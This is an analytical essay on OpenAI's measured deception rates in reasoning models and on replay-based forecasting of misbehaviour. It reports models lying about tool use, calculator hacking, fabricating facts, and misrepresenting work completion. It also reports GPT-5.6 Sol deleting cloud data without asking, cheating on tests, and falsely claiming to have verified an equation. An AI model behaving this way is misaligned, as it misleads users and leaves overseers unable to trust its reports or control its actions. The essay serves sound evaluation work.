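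Calculator hacking seems to come from the model rather than from a change in what people asked it. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report having GPT-5.1 Thinking write new final replies to about 100,000 public WildChat conversations. The model's rate of calculator hacking was similar to its rate in deployment, even though the conversations dated from 2023 and 2024.

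Calculator hacking plausibly explains part of the jump to 7.7%, especially since Williams and colleagues describe it as relatively prevalent. But their description doesn't show how large that part is, because a behaviour can be prevalent compared with their other categories and still be a small fraction of 7.7%. In GPT-5.4 Thinking, for instance, even the most common type of deception appeared in only about 0.3% of responses.

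### GPT-5.2 Thinking: better in traffic, worse in tests

The deception rate in production traffic fell by 79% from GPT-5.1 Thinking to GPT-5.2 Thinking, but deception rates rose in two of OpenAI's three controlled tests.

| Measure | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production traffic | 4.8% | 2.1% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Prompts like those that had elicited deception | – | – | 11.8% | 5.4% |
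| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Coding with an obstacle | 47% | 17% | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Missing images, August version | 87% | 9% | – | – |
| Missing images, lenient output rules | – | – | 34.1% | 54% |
| Missing images, strict output rules | – | – | 34.3% | 88.8% |

The worst result came from questions that asked about a missing image and set strict output rules, such as an instruction to output only an integer. GPT-5.2 Thinking answered 88.8% of these, about the same share as o3 in the August version of the test. OpenAI explains that the model put following the instruction ahead of declining to answer when the two conflicted.

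This explanation fits part of the data well. Strict output rules made almost no difference to GPT-5.1 Thinking, which answered about 34% of the questions either way, but they raised GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate by 35 points. However, GPT-5.2 Thinking also answered 54% of the questions under lenient rules, 20 points more than its predecessor. The conflict with strict instructions therefore explains at most about 35 points of the 55-point rise in the rate under strict rules. OpenAI says strict output requirements only "partly" drove the result.

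Despite this explanation, the behaviour can still cause harm. A developer who asks for a bare integer may have a program that copies the answer into a spreadsheet. If the image upload fails, the spreadsheet fills with invented numbers that look just like real ones. GPT-5 Thinking had shown a related weakness in Apollo's log falsification test, where it reported false values more often when its instructions stated the goal more strongly. OpenAI acknowledges an open trade-off in how strictly a model should put instructions above other considerations.

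OpenAI attributes the coding result to some tasks not matching the codebase the model was working in. When asked to change a program that wasn't there, GPT-5.2 Thinking tended to build it from scratch. OpenAI calls this unintended but "arguably benign", because the model made a real attempt and did not simply claim success.

If the model also told the user what it had done, OpenAI is right that this wasn't deception, and the test counted it wrongly. But it's doubtful that these tasks explain the whole increase. OpenAI's August test had 11 types of obstacle. If the December test had the same 11 in equal numbers, and the mismatched codebase was one of them, the deception rate on that type would have to rise by 88 points to raise the average by 8. That is possible only if the earlier rate for that type was 12% or less. The explanation is more plausible if mismatched codebases made up a larger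 share of the test. If they were a third of the tasks, for example, a rise of 24 points would be enough.

The test results are consistent with the drop in production traffic, because the situations in the tests may be rare in real use. If one response in 10,000 involved both a missing image and a strict output rule, a rise from 34.3% to 88.8% in those cases would add about 0.005 percentage points to the overall rate, too little to notice. The production figure is therefore a better guide to the typical risk for an ordinary ChatGPT user, while the tests are more useful to a developer whose software often creates these situations.

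Running into fewer difficulties is unlikely to be the only reason GPT-5.2 Thinking improved in production traffic. OpenAI found its factual accuracy on par with its predecessors' or slightly better, and a model that ran into far fewer difficulties would probably have made noticeably fewer factual errors. The 54% drop on prompts like those that had elicited deception also suggests a real change in behaviour, since OpenAI chose those prompts for their difficulty.

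### GPT-5.4 Thinking and the rise in false claims about tools

In March 2026, with GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI began forecasting deception by category before a model's release. It used a method it calls deployment simulation, in which it took conversations broadly representative of GPT-5.2 Thinking's recent traffic, had the new model write a new final reply to each, and labelled those replies automatically. OpenAI concluded that the release was unlikely to bring very significant increases in misaligned behaviour, especially in the most concerning categories.

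Williams and colleagues later counted flagged responses in real ChatGPT traffic. They used about 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking from December 2025 and January 2026, and about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 Thinking from two weeks in March 2026. GPT-5 Thinking labelled only the last response in each conversation. The table gives flags per 100,000 responses.

| Category | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.4 Thinking | Change |
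|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 322.3 | +20% |
| Misrepresenting work completion | 256.0 | 259.1 | +1% |
| Conceals uncertainty | 244.0 | 246.8 | +1% |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 206.8 | +218% |
| Claims real-world experiences | 49.0 | 34.5 | −30% |
| Needless confirmation requests | 45.0 | 17.6 | −61% |
| Claims background work | 16.0 | 8.3 | −48% |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 35.2 | +220% |
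| Sum | 953.7 | 1,130.6 | +19% |

The sums are 0.95% of responses for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 1.13% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, but the share of responses with any deception may be lower because one response can belong to several categories. If a model invents a search result, for example, the grader might flag it both for lying about tools and for fabricating facts. The share must be at least as large as the largest category, which is 0.27% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 0.32% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The overall share could therefore in principle have fallen, if GPT-5.4 Thinking's flags overlapped much more. The 1.6% from December came from a separate count of different traffic, so the 0.95% is not a correction of it.

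Most of the increase, 142 of a net 177 flags per 100,000 responses, came from lying about tools, which rose from about one response in 1,540 to one in 480. The rise is about 18 standard errors, so it isn't noise.

A change in what users asked probably doesn't explain the increase either. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 Thinking reply to conversations from GPT-5.2 Thinking's traffic, they found 198 cases of lying about tools per 100,000 responses, close to its 207 in real use. The increase therefore seems to come from the model. But these rates are per response, not per tool call. If GPT-5.4 Thinking used tools three times as often, it could have made three times as many false claims while being just as honest about each result.

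By March 2026, false claims about tools were more than three times as common as they had been a few months earlier. It is debatable whether this rise is "very significant", because the rate was still only 0.2%. But o3 was notorious for this kind of deception, and OpenAI's August 2025 training included broken tools specifically to discourage it.

The smaller changes deserve less weight. Williams and colleagues found that rates often varied more from week to week with the same model than from one model to the next, so a 20% rise in fabricated facts could reflect a shift in what people were using ChatGPT for. When they preregistered their predictions, they also mistakenly transcribed GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which they later corrected. Using the uncorrected number would make the rise look more than fourfold.

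The fall in needless confirmation requests helps users, but it has little to do with honesty, because asking whether to go ahead with a clear request wastes the user's time without necessarily misleading them. Without that category, the sum rises by 22%.

### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

In April 2026, OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.5 would have higher rates than GPT-5.4 Thinking in some categories and lower rates in others. Fabricated facts appeared to increase, but OpenAI suspected that the software it uses to remove identifying details from conversations was causing false alarms, perhaps more for one model than the other. For example, if the software replaced a name with a placeholder, the model might note in its chain of thought that it doesn't know the name, but supply one anyway.

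This is a reasonable caution, though OpenAI presented it as something to investigate, not as an established cause. The forecasts can also be far off. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, Williams and colleagues predicted 127 cases of fabricated facts per 100,000 responses and found 322 in real use. So a forecast that one model will fabricate somewhat more than another is weak evidence by itself.

Apollo Research found a clearer deterioration in one test. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. It took no deceptive actions in Apollo's other covert-action tasks. GPT-5.5 lied more often about the programming task even though it was more likely to recognise alignment tests, with moderate or stronger signs of awareness in 22.1% of samples, compared with 17.3% for GPT-5.4.

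OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives a more favourable forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT. OpenAI expected the model to conceal uncertainty 10% less often than GPT-5.5 and to misrepresent work completion about 30% less often. OpenAI also looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in the simulated replies and found none.

OpenAI singled out these two changes using a 10% significance threshold and did not correct for testing several categories at once. If it tested eight independent categories and none had changed, there would be a 57% chance of at least one false positive. The 10% reduction in particular could easily disappear in real use.

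OpenAI also saw increases that it did not consider especially risky. It said that fabricated facts were very rare overall and that the grader for this category was known to be less precise. Low precision is a good reason to distrust the absolute rate but a weaker reason to dismiss an increase, since false alarms may have affected both models about equally.

The simulation found no calculator hacking, but an earlier simulation had underestimated the same behaviour. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and later found 35.2. OpenAI has since changed its simulation method, so the newer result may be more reliable.

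OpenAI found that in long coding jobs inside the company, GPT-5.6 Sol more often took actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. It also saw the model cheat on tasks and fabricate research results, though it says the rates remained low. In one case, the model updated a research draft to claim that it had computed and verified an equation when, by OpenAI's account, it knew it had not. After the user challenged the claim, the model found that its script had simply inserted the expected answer.

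OpenAI suspects that GPT-5.6 Sol's greater persistence was partly responsible. A model that keeps trying has more chances to finish a difficult job, but also to take a shortcut and misreport it. METR also saw the model cheat on test tasks, in one case by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer, though cheating is not deception if the model admits to it.

Deception in ChatGPT can therefore become rarer while false reports about coding work become more common. Williams and colleagues' ChatGPT counts exclude employee traffic and Codex, so they wouldn't include a case like the false claim about the equation.

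### GPT-6 Astra and the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as its most aligned model. Its evidence includes a test of whether models go beyond the intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, while Astra never did.

This is a large improvement, but the test measures restraint more than honesty. A model that stays within its scope on an impossible task could admit that it failed or deceptively claim that it succeeded, and a test for overstepping would not distinguish between the two.

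Apollo Research was also cautious about the low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests of Astra. Transformer, a publication covering AI, reported that Apollo said these rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction, because Astra so often showed awareness of being tested. Counts from real conversations would help here, although Astra's lower monitorability is a problem for them too. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool use in its external deployment, so it should have much of the data needed to count false claims about tools.

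OpenAI had planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says OpenAI shelved it because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had reported a perfect score for Astra on that kind of behaviour. The reported reason concerns what the model did without permission and does not indicate whether GPT-6.1 Astra was more or less honest with users about its work.

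## Whether counts for different models can be compared

OpenAI has published four sets of deception counts since December 2024. It changed the conversations, categories and monitors from one set to the next, so rates from different sets can differ even if the models behave alike.

| Models and rates | Traffic | Unit | What counts | Monitor | Published validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1: 0.17% (December 2024) | About 102,000 responses to synthetic prompts | Response | Knowingly false information, or omissions that could create a false belief | An early deception monitor | Review of flags; about half involved imagined policies |
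| o3: 4.8%; GPT-5 Thinking: 2.1% (August 2025) | Conversations representative of production; number and dates undisclosed | Response | Misrepresenting reasoning or actions; includes missing citations | Chain-of-thought monitor, then a classifier for type; models undisclosed | 81% precision, 84% recall |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking: 7.7%; GPT-5.2 Thinking: 1.6% (December 2025) | Pre-release A/B tests; number and dates undisclosed | Not stated, presumably response | Same definition; partial list of categories, including reward hacking | Chain-of-thought monitors; models undisclosed | None |
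| GPT-5.2 Thinking: at most 0.95%; GPT-5.4 Thinking: at most 1.13% (June 2026) | Filtered ChatGPT traffic after release; about 200,000 and 700,000 conversations | Last response in a conversation | Eight separate categories | GPT-5 Thinking at high reasoning effort, with a prompt for each category | Refers to earlier validation; no new figures |

The o1 figure, 0.17%, is the least comparable because it comes from synthetic prompts. Taken at face value, it would make o3 28 times as deceptive as o1. TechCrunch's *OpenAI's o1 model sure tries to deceive humans a lot* (2024) cited the rate alongside ChatGPT's 300 million users, but it can't be scaled up to real users because they ask for different things.

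### What can move the rate

Suppose a model deceives users in 1% of casual chats and 5% of research tasks. If research tasks grow from 20% to 40% of its traffic and the rest is casual chat, its overall rate rises from 1.8% to 2.6%, a 44% increase, with no change in the model.

The mix of questions that GPT-5 Thinking gets in ChatGPT depends partly on a router, which OpenAI continuously retrains on signals such as when users switch models. The router could therefore start sending it harder questions, which would probably raise the deception rate. The season may matter too, because the June 2026 count for GPT-5.2 Thinking covers 11 December to 31 January, when many students and office workers are on holiday for part of the time.

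Tools and system prompts can also change the rate. A new tool gives a model more actions it could misreport, and a system prompt can add a rule it could break. OpenAI's system prompt required GPT-5 Thinking to give sources, and without that rule many of the model's flags for missing citations would presumably have disappeared.

OpenAI measured the 2.1% rate on a near-final version of GPT-5 Thinking, and the December 2025 rates in tests before release. Late changes to a model are usually small, but developers often make them to fix problems that such tests reveal. For models already public, such as o3, OpenAI uses the latest version in its comparisons, and that version may differ slightly from the one it launched.

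Changing the categories can affect one model's count much more than another's. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in its study of the GPT-5 series. Its rate was therefore above 0.32% of responses, the rate of fabricated facts in GPT-5.4 Thinking. In GPT-5.2 Thinking, the rate of calculator hacking was only 0.011%. Leaving this category out would barely change GPT-5.2 Thinking's total but could noticeably lower GPT-5.1 Thinking's. The August 2025 monitor predates the discovery of calculator hacking, and it's unclear whether the monitor would have caught this behaviour under another heading, such as lying about tools.

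The way OpenAI samples responses could also affect the flag rate. Suppose half of all chats are short, with one response each, and half are long, with nine. Suppose also that 1% of responses in short chats are flagged, and 3% in long ones. Sampling evenly from all responses gives a flag rate of 2.8%, because nine in ten responses come from long chats. Sampling one response from each chat gives 2%. OpenAI has not said how it sampled responses for the 2025 counts.

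The week-to-week variation that Williams and colleagues found gives some idea of the combined size of these effects. For the median category, the rate varied more within a single model's deployment than between adjacent models. The differences between models were larger only in categories above the 75th percentile for variation.

Some of the weekly variation is probably chance. The GPT-5.2 Thinking sample averaged about 27,000 conversations a week. At a rate of 11 per 100,000, a category would have about three flags in an average week, but could easily have one or six. OpenAI also updated system prompts during these periods, so the variation doesn't come from users alone. It is still unsafe to read a small change in one category as a change in the model.

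The total is more stable than the figures for individual categories because it includes many more flags and the categories don't all rise and fall together. A halving of the total, like the one from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking, is therefore harder to attribute to an unusual week than a halving in one rare category.

The December 2025 comparison may avoid many of these problems. Companies normally assign users at random in an A/B test, so both versions get a similar mix of requests. If GPT-5.1 Thinking was the old version in the test of GPT-5.2 Thinking, the fall from 7.7% to 1.6% is better controlled than any other comparison in the table. But OpenAI refers only to "pre-release AB-test traffic", and the GPT-5.1 Thinking figure could instead come from a test before that model's own release.

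### Two rates for GPT-5.2 Thinking

GPT-5.2 Thinking appears in two of the counts, which gives a rough measure of how much the counting method affects the results. Its rate was 1.6% in December 2025 and at most 0.95% in June 2026, so the December rate was at least about 1.7 times the June rate for nominally the same model.

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the June and December figures. The June figure comes from about 200,000 conversations, so its standard error is about 0.02 percentage points. The gap would fall within two standard errors only if the December figure came from fewer than about 1,500 responses, and OpenAI described its samples as large.

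The traffic differed in ways that could explain some of the gap. The December count came from trial users before release, and the June count from ordinary use afterwards. Williams and colleagues also excluded some conversations, including those with file attachments. If 10% of the trial conversations had attachments and the rest had a deception rate of 0.95%, the conversations with attachments would need a rate of 7.4%, nearly eight times as high, to bring the total to 1.6%. Attachments therefore seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

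Differences between the graders are at least as plausible a cause. In June, each grader looked for one behaviour, with its own description. OpenAI's list of what the December monitors covered ended with "among others", so they may have flagged responses that fit none of the eight June categories. For example, the December list included reward hacking, but the June list includes only one form of it, calculator hacking. The December monitors may also have raised more false alarms, and OpenAI published no precision for either count.

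OpenAI suspected that its removal of identifying details was causing false alarms. If these also affected the June data, they would have raised the lower of the two rates, biasing the comparison in the opposite direction.

The gap of at least 0.65 percentage points is larger than the 0.5-point difference between GPT-5 Thinking's 2.1% and GPT-5.2 Thinking's 1.6%. Those two rates come from different counts, so a change in method alone could explain the difference. The comparison between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking is less affected by this problem because OpenAI ran the same monitor on both.

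### Holding the conversations fixed

Deployment simulation addresses the difference in traffic by giving a new model the same conversations as an old one. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Take a random sample of user messages from the recent traffic of a released model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
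3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix a grader for each, and use the rate in the new replies as the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real traffic and compare.

The notation *r*(X → Y) means the rate when model X answers conversations from model Y's traffic. Comparing *r*(X → Y) with *r*(Y → Y) changes the model but keeps the users, their requests and the graders the same. Each replay covers a single reply. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

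The conversations still contain the old model's words up to the final reply. If o3 claimed two turns earlier to have run code, a new model continuing the conversation has to go along with the claim, correct it or ignore it. In real use, the new model might never have made that claim.

Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Thinking, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories, including the eight kinds of deception. The others were mostly disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence.

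### How accurate the forecasts were

Deployment simulation's most favourable result was in predicting the direction of large changes. In 13 cases, the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%). OpenAI's usual test, which uses challenging prompts that made earlier models misbehave, was right in 7 (54%).

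Three of the usual test's six misses involve extremism, where it predicted no change because no model gave an unsafe reply to its challenging prompts. In the remaining ten cases, deployment simulation was right nine times and the usual test seven times. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the usual test in 16. The simulation still did better, but by less than the headline percentages suggest.

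These comparisons don't cover deception, because the challenging prompts test only for disallowed content. Relative to GPT-5.2 Thinking's measured rates, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 Thinking got the direction of change right in six of the eight deception categories. The other two, fabricated facts and calculator hacking, rose despite forecasts of a fall. The eight forecasts add up to 1.00% of responses, and the measured rates to 1.13%. These totals are fairly close partly because errors in different categories cancelled out.

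A forecast also has to beat the simplest alternative, which is to assume that nothing will change. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how unlikely it made the number of flags they later found. For a predicted rate *p*, with *K* flags in *N* responses, the score is

−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*,

and lower is better. They registered their hypotheses and forecasts before GPT-5.4 Thinking came out. After the release they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts, still without having looked at the results. Once they had seen the results, they found and corrected errors in the figures for both comparisons. In the table, the *p*-value is the probability of an advantage at least this large if the simulation were really no better.

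| Forecasts for GPT-5.4 Thinking | Better than assuming no change | Better than challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered before release | 11 of 20 categories (*p* = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (*p* = 0.13) |
| Updated after release, results unseen | 12 of 20 (*p* = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (*p* = 0.006) |
| Corrected after seeing the results | 11 of 20 (*p* = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (*p* = 0.047) |

Overall, the simulation was no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 Thinking would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 Thinking. OpenAI's pre-release forecasts did not clearly beat either that assumption or estimates from challenging prompts. The simulation's advantage over challenging prompts is statistically significant in the corrected analysis, but Williams and colleagues say it should not count as confirmation, because they made the correction after seeing the results.

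Deception accounts for most of the overall result because common behaviours have more weight in the score. The simulation did best on lying about tools, where it forecast the rise almost exactly, and worst on fabricated facts. These two results nearly cancel in the score, and the poor forecast for calculator hacking accounts for most of what remains. Without calculator hacking, the simulation would have done about as well as assuming no change.

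The simulation was closer than the no-change assumption in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It was closer in only 3 of the 9 that changed less, where assuming no change is more likely to be accurate. This pattern suits a safety check, since developers mainly want warning of large increases. But they don't know in advance which categories will change, so they can't tell which forecasts to rely on.

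### Where the errors came from

The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI. If the true rate was 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. The worst error was for calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common in GPT-5.4 Thinking as the simulation had predicted.

To find out why, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 Thinking's own conversations with GPT-5.4 Thinking. The model and the users were the same as in the real traffic, so any remaining difference could come only from the simulated environment or from chance. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the simulation generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's, which they have since fixed.

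This gives some support to comparing models by replay. If the replay environment makes every model look 30% more deceptive, the ratio between two models doesn't change. An error that affects only one of them would distort the comparison. For example, calculator hacking requires a browser tool, so a replay in which that tool works differently could hide the behaviour in a model that normally shows it, without affecting the results for other models.

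Tool use is a more serious problem for replays, because a web page may have changed since the original conversation and OpenAI can't let an untested model edit live files. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, giving the simulator the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. For each session, they then showed a real ending and a simulated one to a judge based on GPT-5.4. The judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

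When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding sessions in this way, its misbehaviour rates were close to those in the real sessions. Comparing rates is a more direct check than testing whether the simulation fools a judge, because a judge could miss a flaw that affects the model's behaviour. However, the result applies only to coding sessions inside one company. It does not extend to the earlier ChatGPT replays, which did not use this kind of simulation.

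### Replays with public conversations

Outsiders can't repeat this work on OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a set of roughly one million conversations from people who received free access to older ChatGPT models and agreed to have their transcripts released. Sheahan and Carroll compared the results of their WildChat replays with those from production traffic.

Williams and colleagues found that the estimates tracked production rates, but only loosely, with 95% of them within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. The average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat, compared with 1.75-fold with recent ChatGPT traffic. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better in a category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

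For deception, the relationship is much weaker. Sheahan and Carroll identified six categories as most connected to work with tools and longer tasks, and the errors for these were about 37 times as large as for the other categories. All six are among the eight kinds of deception, and they include lying about tools and misrepresenting work completion, two of o3's best-known faults. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting, which gives a model little chance to lie about something like a failed search.

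Outsiders also have to judge replies without seeing the chain of thought. Leaving it out roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty, which makes sense because a model's doubt often appears only in its reasoning.

Anyone can give public conversations to models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll collected replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts from 15 models by four developers, and asked GPT-5.4 Thinking to mark misaligned replies. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool that uses invented scenarios, the two rankings agreed closely (a rank correlation of 0.97). But GPT-5.4 Thinking could mark a reply for any kind of problem, so its ranking doesn't measure deception alone. Sheahan and Carroll also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models.

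### A replay of o3 against GPT-5 Thinking

Sheahan and Carroll included both o3 and GPT-5 Thinking in their WildChat replays, so OpenAI has compared the two on the same conversations. However, their post shows results for individual models only in charts, with no deception rate for either model in the text. Williams and colleagues' replays of real ChatGPT traffic start with GPT-5 Thinking's conversations and do not include o3.

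OpenAI probably has the data for a better comparison. Sheahan and Carroll say they checked their WildChat results against production estimates from at least about 200,000 conversations per model. If that includes o3, OpenAI could publish the 2026 categories for o3 and GPT-5 Thinking side by side. It could also replay o3's conversations with GPT-5 Thinking, which would split the drop into two parts:

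*r*(GPT-5 → GPT-5) − *r*(o3 → o3) = [*r*(GPT-5 → o3) − *r*(o3 → o3)] + [*r*(GPT-5 → GPT-5) − *r*(GPT-5 → o3)].

The first bracket is the effect of changing the model, and the second is the effect of changing the traffic. Suppose o3 and GPT-5 Thinking again had rates of 4.8% and 2.1% in their own traffic, and GPT-5 Thinking had a rate of 2.4% on o3's conversations. The model would then account for 2.4 points of the 2.7-point drop. If its rate on o3's conversations were 4.0%, the model would account for only 0.8 points, and most of the drop would come from differences in what people asked. Having o3 answer GPT-5 Thinking's conversations as well would show whether o3's earlier replies had affected the result.

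Simply replaying the same conversations with both models would not separate honesty from competence, because GPT-5 Thinking might still run into fewer failures. OpenAI's tool simulation could help because it can reproduce a failure from the original conversation, such as a lost connection. If both models received the same error at the same point, their deception rates would show how each responds to failures in situations that came from users rather than OpenAI's test designers.

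The replay would also rely on a monitor that reads two different models' reasoning. Grading the replies again against the record of tool calls, without the chain of thought, would show whether the drop in false claims about tools depends on what each model writes in its reasoning.
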